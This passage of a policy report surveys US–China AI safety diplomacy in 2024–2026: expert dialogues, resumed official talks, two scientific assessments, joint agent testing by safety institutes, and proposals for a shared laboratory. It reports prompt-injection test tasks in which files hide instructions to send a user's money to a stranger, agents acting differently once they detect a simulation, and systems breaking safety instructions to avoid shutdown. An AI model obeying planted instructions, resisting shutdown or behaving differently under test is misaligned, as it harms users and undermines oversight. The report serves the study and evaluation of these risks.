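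The association's standing was unclear for months. According to Concordia AI, an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed in July 2025 that the founding institutions had acted "with the support of the government". A year later the association held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than seventy people, including members of delegations from the United States and Britain. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes the association as "representing China" in its exchanges with foreign institutes.

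The Chinese scientists and policy experts in these dialogues can reach China's leaders. Academics in China often bring policy ideas to the leadership, and concern about AI safety seems to have spread this way. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that this concern began among elite scientists and by July 2024 had reached a major Communist Party document, which called for safety oversight. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI, and that July he warned publicly that systems able to improve themselves might escape human control. Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in a speech in July 2026. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, so it leaves out contrary Chinese statements.

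Scientists' access to a leader is only useful if the leader is willing to act. Singer and colleagues found that the association had not yet led to substantial safety rules in China, especially on testing advanced models. They suspect the government backs it mainly to gain China a place in international discussions, while the government's immediate priority is economic growth. The scientists keep their access only by staying useful to a state with those priorities. Evangelista found a similar trade-off between freedom and access in the Soviet Union.

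This dependence also makes it hard for foreigners to know whose views they are hearing. The London statement offers some evidence that the Chinese signatories speak for themselves. It argues that delayed release matters most for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Such a delay would affect Chinese developers like DeepSeek, whose open model R1 was a national success. In a May 2026 essay that Concordia AI summarises, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. Scholars who only repeated what suited Chinese industry would more likely have agreed with her.

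### Official talks resume

After the 2024 talks, the US and Chinese governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing (13–15 May) and China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months.

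The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as the main negotiators, and covers AI in one sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed this was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

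Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, instead called the subject "artificial intelligence" in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026). More seriously, nobody had explained which incidents would justify a warning or what it would contain.

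The November round was supposed to deal with this. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary, quotes a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that there had been too little time for specifics in September. It suggests that the sides should define a serious loss of control and agree on how quickly each must report one. On 10 November, Bessent told a New York audience that he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

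Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, which would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week the US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

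It is unclear whether the separate AI round took place. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date, and no public confirmation had appeared by early December. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or the round may have been postponed.

### Did the dialogues contribute?

Scientists and track two participants proposed much of this before governments adopted it. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in 2024. In July 2025, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua centres and several Western institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. Xiao Qian called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit began. Bessent's concern about non-state actors also matches the London statement of the previous month and one of the exercises in Dubai. However,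 an incident channel is a fairly obvious idea. Commentators immediately compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and a Treasury official could have made the same comparison independently.

The dialogues plausibly have a path to decision-makers in Beijing, through people such as Fu Ying and Xue Lan, but a path in Washington is harder to find. Kahl served under Biden, and the Americans leading the talks are trade and finance officials, who are unlikely to have spent much time at AI safety meetings. The two governments do not credit the dialogues in their public announcements either. The lack of credit proves little this early, since Wiesner took more than two decades to write about what his Pugwash contacts had meant to him.

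New cyber capabilities explain the timing better. On the day Trump's visit began, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI was advancing. A month earlier, the London signatories had written that AI systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Scientists and officials may therefore have been reacting to the same systems, in which case the resemblance between the statement and Bessent's words would not be evidence of influence. Track two meetings had also continued throughout the two-year silence without ending it.

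Trade bargaining also mattered. Negotiators trying to extend a tariff truce brought AI into the official talks, and a dialogue on shared dangers is easy to agree on when tariffs and chips are in dispute. The expert dialogues more plausibly influenced the content of the governments' agreement than their decision to reach one. When leaders wanted something to announce, Chinese experts already had a worked-out proposal.

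The main complaint about the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is that they produce many declarations but little change. Even Concordia AI observed that much of the Shanghai statement echoed earlier ones. Xue Lan, who has signed several of the statements, said in April 2026 that existing international agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". The most damaging evidence is in the statements themselves. In 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit systems that enable cyberattacks, but two years later the London signatories were asking who should get access to such systems first.

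Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute co-hosted the Venice meeting, replies that companies and security agencies now drive AI development, and that only scientists who know the technology from the inside and do not profit from it have the moral weight to push back. This is a good reason for scientists to speak, but it doesn't explain why a fifth statement should succeed when the first four did not. The London signatories give a better answer. They argue that events have borne out their warnings and that a legal compact should now replace voluntary promises. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that Washington will not accept one soon. A definition of a reportable incident is a smaller request, and track two experts have already done some of the work on it.

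## Shared assessments, joint testing and proposals for a common laboratory

Before governments can agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, they need a similar understanding of what AI systems can do and how they fail. Two groups of scientists now write assessments meant to provide that understanding. These assessments are an example of science in diplomacy, for which the usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

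### Two scientific assessments

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the November 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, nominated advisers who commented on the draft, but the writers had full discretion over the text. They concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and dropped subjects like copyright and privacy that the first edition covered.

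The United Nations has a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set its size at 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality, and restricted it to non-military uses of AI. The Secretary-General picked the members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) came out in July, about four months after the members first met. The report has a much wider scope, including jobs, child safety, the environment and the gap between rich and poor countries.

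Despite the difference in scope, the UN panel shares the safety report's concern about control. Its members found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, and the text represents their "broad consensus". This is better evidence of agreement among experts than an IDAIS statement, because concern about AI was not a condition of membership. But the two assessments are not independent, because Bengio leads both and two other UN panel members are senior advisers to the safety report. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who convened IDAIS with Bengio, are also senior advisers to the report.

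Neither group recommends policies. The UN resolution calls for work that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This restraint probably makes it easier for scientists from rival states to sign the same text. The drawback is that both groups leave governments to resolve the "evidence dilemma" they describe, in which governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late.

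There are a few signs that governments in the United States and China use the safety report. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting in July 2026 where participants discussed California's rules on reporting AI incidents, which draw partly on the report. Participants also said that its division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. But the remarks are anonymous, and Chinese officials could have arrived at such a broad division themselves.

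The US government supports neither assessment. It endorsed the first edition of the safety report and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to back the final version. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the UN panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported. The American delegate said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate", in a speech quoted by Euronews (2026). The objection is to the institution more than to its science, so better evidence is unlikely to remove it.

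### The UN panel's independence

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden object to the panel for a different reason. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that readers cannot tell how independent the panel is of companies and governments. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or conditions and has not published its members' financial interests. It warns that AI developers assess their own products, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The critics also think that the phrase "broad consensus" hides disagreements the panel was supposed to document, and that its emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of its best-known members.

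They want the panel to publish its methods, its deliberations and any minority views. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which is housed in a UN office with policy aims of its own. Virginia Dignum, one of these critics, supports the idea of a panel and served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

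The United Nations' *FAQ*, written before the article, comes closest to a reply. It says that members must disclose their interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. This largely answers the fear that governments edit the text, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The complaint about money and interests remains, because members can disclose these to the UN without the public seeing them. In February, Britain's delegate had asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement, which would have met part of the criticism in advance.

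Distance from governments can be a disadvantage. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries slow and cautious but also makes it awkward for a government to deny later what it approved. The US and Chinese governments have not approved any of the text of either AI assessment, so they can dispute the findings more easily.

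### Testing the same model in different countries

The AI safety institutes produce their own evidence by testing models. Their international network began in November 2024 and dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor its association, CnAISDA, is a member.

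The network started with a small pilot in which American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same questions and compared the settings each had chosen. Its third exercise, in July 2025, was more ambitious and included all the members except the United States. They tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

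In the part led by Singapore, two models each received 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The models acted as agents with simulated tools. Some requests were plainly malicious, such as a request for help obtaining a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the instruction and complete the user's request. In a third group, the request was risky or unclear, as when two contacts shared a name, and a careful agent would ask which one the user meant.

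Native speakers then graded what the agents had done. The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open model averaged 23%. The danger is smaller than these pass rates suggest, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or mishandling its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

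The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test, and several of their difficulties would matter to any agreement between governments:

- Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. The tool then failed, and a translation mistake could look like a difference in safety between languages.
- Graders disagreed about what was safe. They had no common answer, for instance, on whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's identity.
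- Two other AI models also graded the agents. They disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. Both treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.
- Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and a few carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing so in real life.

Each language was tested in a single run of 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points equals about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore do not rank the languages. They advise testers to settle ambiguous cases in advance and report each kind of risk separately.

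British, European and Australian testers ran a second part on hacking, using two open models and two public sets of security puzzles. They varied the instructions, the tools, the computing budget and the randomness of the models' answers. Most of these changes made little difference to the results, and the choice of puzzle set mattered most. For 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others, so a laboratory that tried each puzzle once could have reported a quite different score by chance.

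The models tested are now old, but the measurement problem remains. The legal compact on hacking ability that the IDAIS signatories proposed in London would work only if American and Chinese testers got similar results from the same model. Institutes from friendly countries found this difficult even when they shared software and grading guides. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether tremors were earthquakes or bomb tests, but seismometers at least measured the same ground motion.

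The network does not seem to have held another exercise since; *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found none as of November 2026. In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests and keep the results comparable. The guidance is public, so Chinese testers can use it without joining the network.

### The Singapore Consensus

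Chinese scientists took part in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It came out of a meeting that April of about a hundred researchers from eleven countries, including staff of leading American companies and Chinese universities. Singapore's government hosted the meeting, and Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Xue Lan helped plan it. The participants divided safety research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for work that competitors could share without losing an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

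Agreeing on research questions is easier than agreeing on limits, and the document has no budget or joint programme. Still, it includes people whom the network of institutes leaves out, and it gives scientists in Beijing and California a reason to work on the same problem separately, which avoids most of the security risks of working together.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Some people want to go further and build a common laboratory. They often call it a "CERN for AI", but they mean quite different things by it.

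The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European version in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). Europe and close partners would pool roughly €30–35 billion over three years to develop advanced, trustworthy AI and depend less on American companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also made the comparison with CERN in February 2025, when she announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. These plans might strengthen Europe, but they are not meant to bring rivals together.

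A safety laboratory would come closer to science for diplomacy. Ho and colleagues described one, the "AI Safety Project", in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would give researchers from many countries the computing power and access to models that academics lack. Ho and colleagues recognised that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and that companies might refuse to share their models.

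The most radical plan is the *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. A single secure institution would develop the most advanced AI, and governments would ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race between developers if every major power joined and complied. But the United States and China would first have to give up their own programmes, which requires more trust than the laboratory could be expected to create.

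CERN is a poor model for a common AI safety laboratory. Under its founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. European governments could accept these terms because particle physics had little military use by then. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software has immediate military use, and publishing it would also make it available to criminals. A safety laboratory would need to keep some of its results secret, and its members would then argue over who could see them.

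CERN also had no private competitors, since no company wanted to build a giant particle accelerator. But AI companies already own the best models and employ many of the best researchers. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while AI developers have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A shared laboratory might also be too slow. The international ITER fusion reactor is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it.

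China is promoting another kind of institution, an intergovernmental World AI Cooperation Organization that would tentatively be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. China presents it as a way to help poorer countries build their own AI. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had taken part, and described it as largely for show. This help may appeal to more governments later. In consultations before the UN's July dialogue on AI, governments ranked building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

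The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Neither organisation was designed for the two rivals to discuss safety.

### What rivals could share

An exchange must not help a rival more than it reduces the danger, and this condition applies most strongly to technical work. The United States met it in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials could explain the locks without revealing much about the warheads, and both countries were safer if nobody could fire a Soviet missile without permission.

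*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for similar opportunities in AI. It assesses four kinds of work for four dangers: joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | What rivals could share | What they would need to protect |
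|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used | Chip designs and data centre security |
| Protocols: written rules and good practice | Definitions of an AI incident, safety frameworks | Detailed practice in national security |
| Infrastructure: computers and software for research | Open software for running tests | Large computing clusters, details of national systems |
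| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests for cyberattacks and weapons, techniques for drawing out a model's full ability |

They judge verification and protocols to be the safer choices. A method for confirming a developer's claim need not reveal anything new about the model, and a protocol mostly writes down what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its answers on many tasks, and a technique that helps a tester measure a dangerous ability also helps someone who wants to use it. Infrastructure is risky because the same computers can run safety experiments or train an AI weapon.

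The ranking is plausible but covers only half of the fourth condition, since Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area for later research. The safest subjects may also be the least useful. Agreeing on the definition of an incident carries almost no risk, for example, but neither government could use that definition to determine whether the other's newest model is dangerous. Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk, two of Bucknall's co-authors, work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and has an interest in finding that cooperation is possible.

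Their argument suggests how the network could work with China without making it a member. Chinese testers could join an exercise on fraud or leaked personal data, which would involve few secrets and benefit from Mandarin speakers. Hacking tests are harder to share, although the 2025 exercise used public puzzles and open models. Even the network's members withhold some material from the public. Canada's institute argues for openness about how evaluators work, but would keep test questions on biological weapons and cyberattacks secret.

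### Export controls, research security and model theft

The law rules out some work that scientists might consider safe. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a shared computing cluster intended to soften that policy would need exceptions to it. Under American export rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague may also count as exporting it, even in California. Published research is generally exempt, which is one reason reports and research agendas are easier to produce together than software or experiments.

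The controls can also affect allies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. An institute in London or Tokyo that depends on American models could presumably lose access in the same way.

Universities also run checks. A researcher who wants to work with a foreign colleague may have to look for military ties, consult sanctions lists and consider how others could misuse the results. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the particular technology. A harmless project on translating safety tests could fail them because of a partner's employer. Even so, China has been American researchers' most common foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, though most of their papers in the field have no foreign author.

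Accusations of theft make this cooperation harder to defend. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres to benefit China. Inspectors checking a rival's computing power would visit similar data centres. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained its models on the answers of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the developers they accuse. The accusations matter for joint testing because a foreign tester also has to send a model large numbers of difficult questions and keep the answers.

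Anyone can download and test open-weight models without the developer's help. The American institute did so with DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and published a report on their shortcomings and risks. Chinese institutes cannot examine the leading American models in the same way, because the developers do not release the weights.
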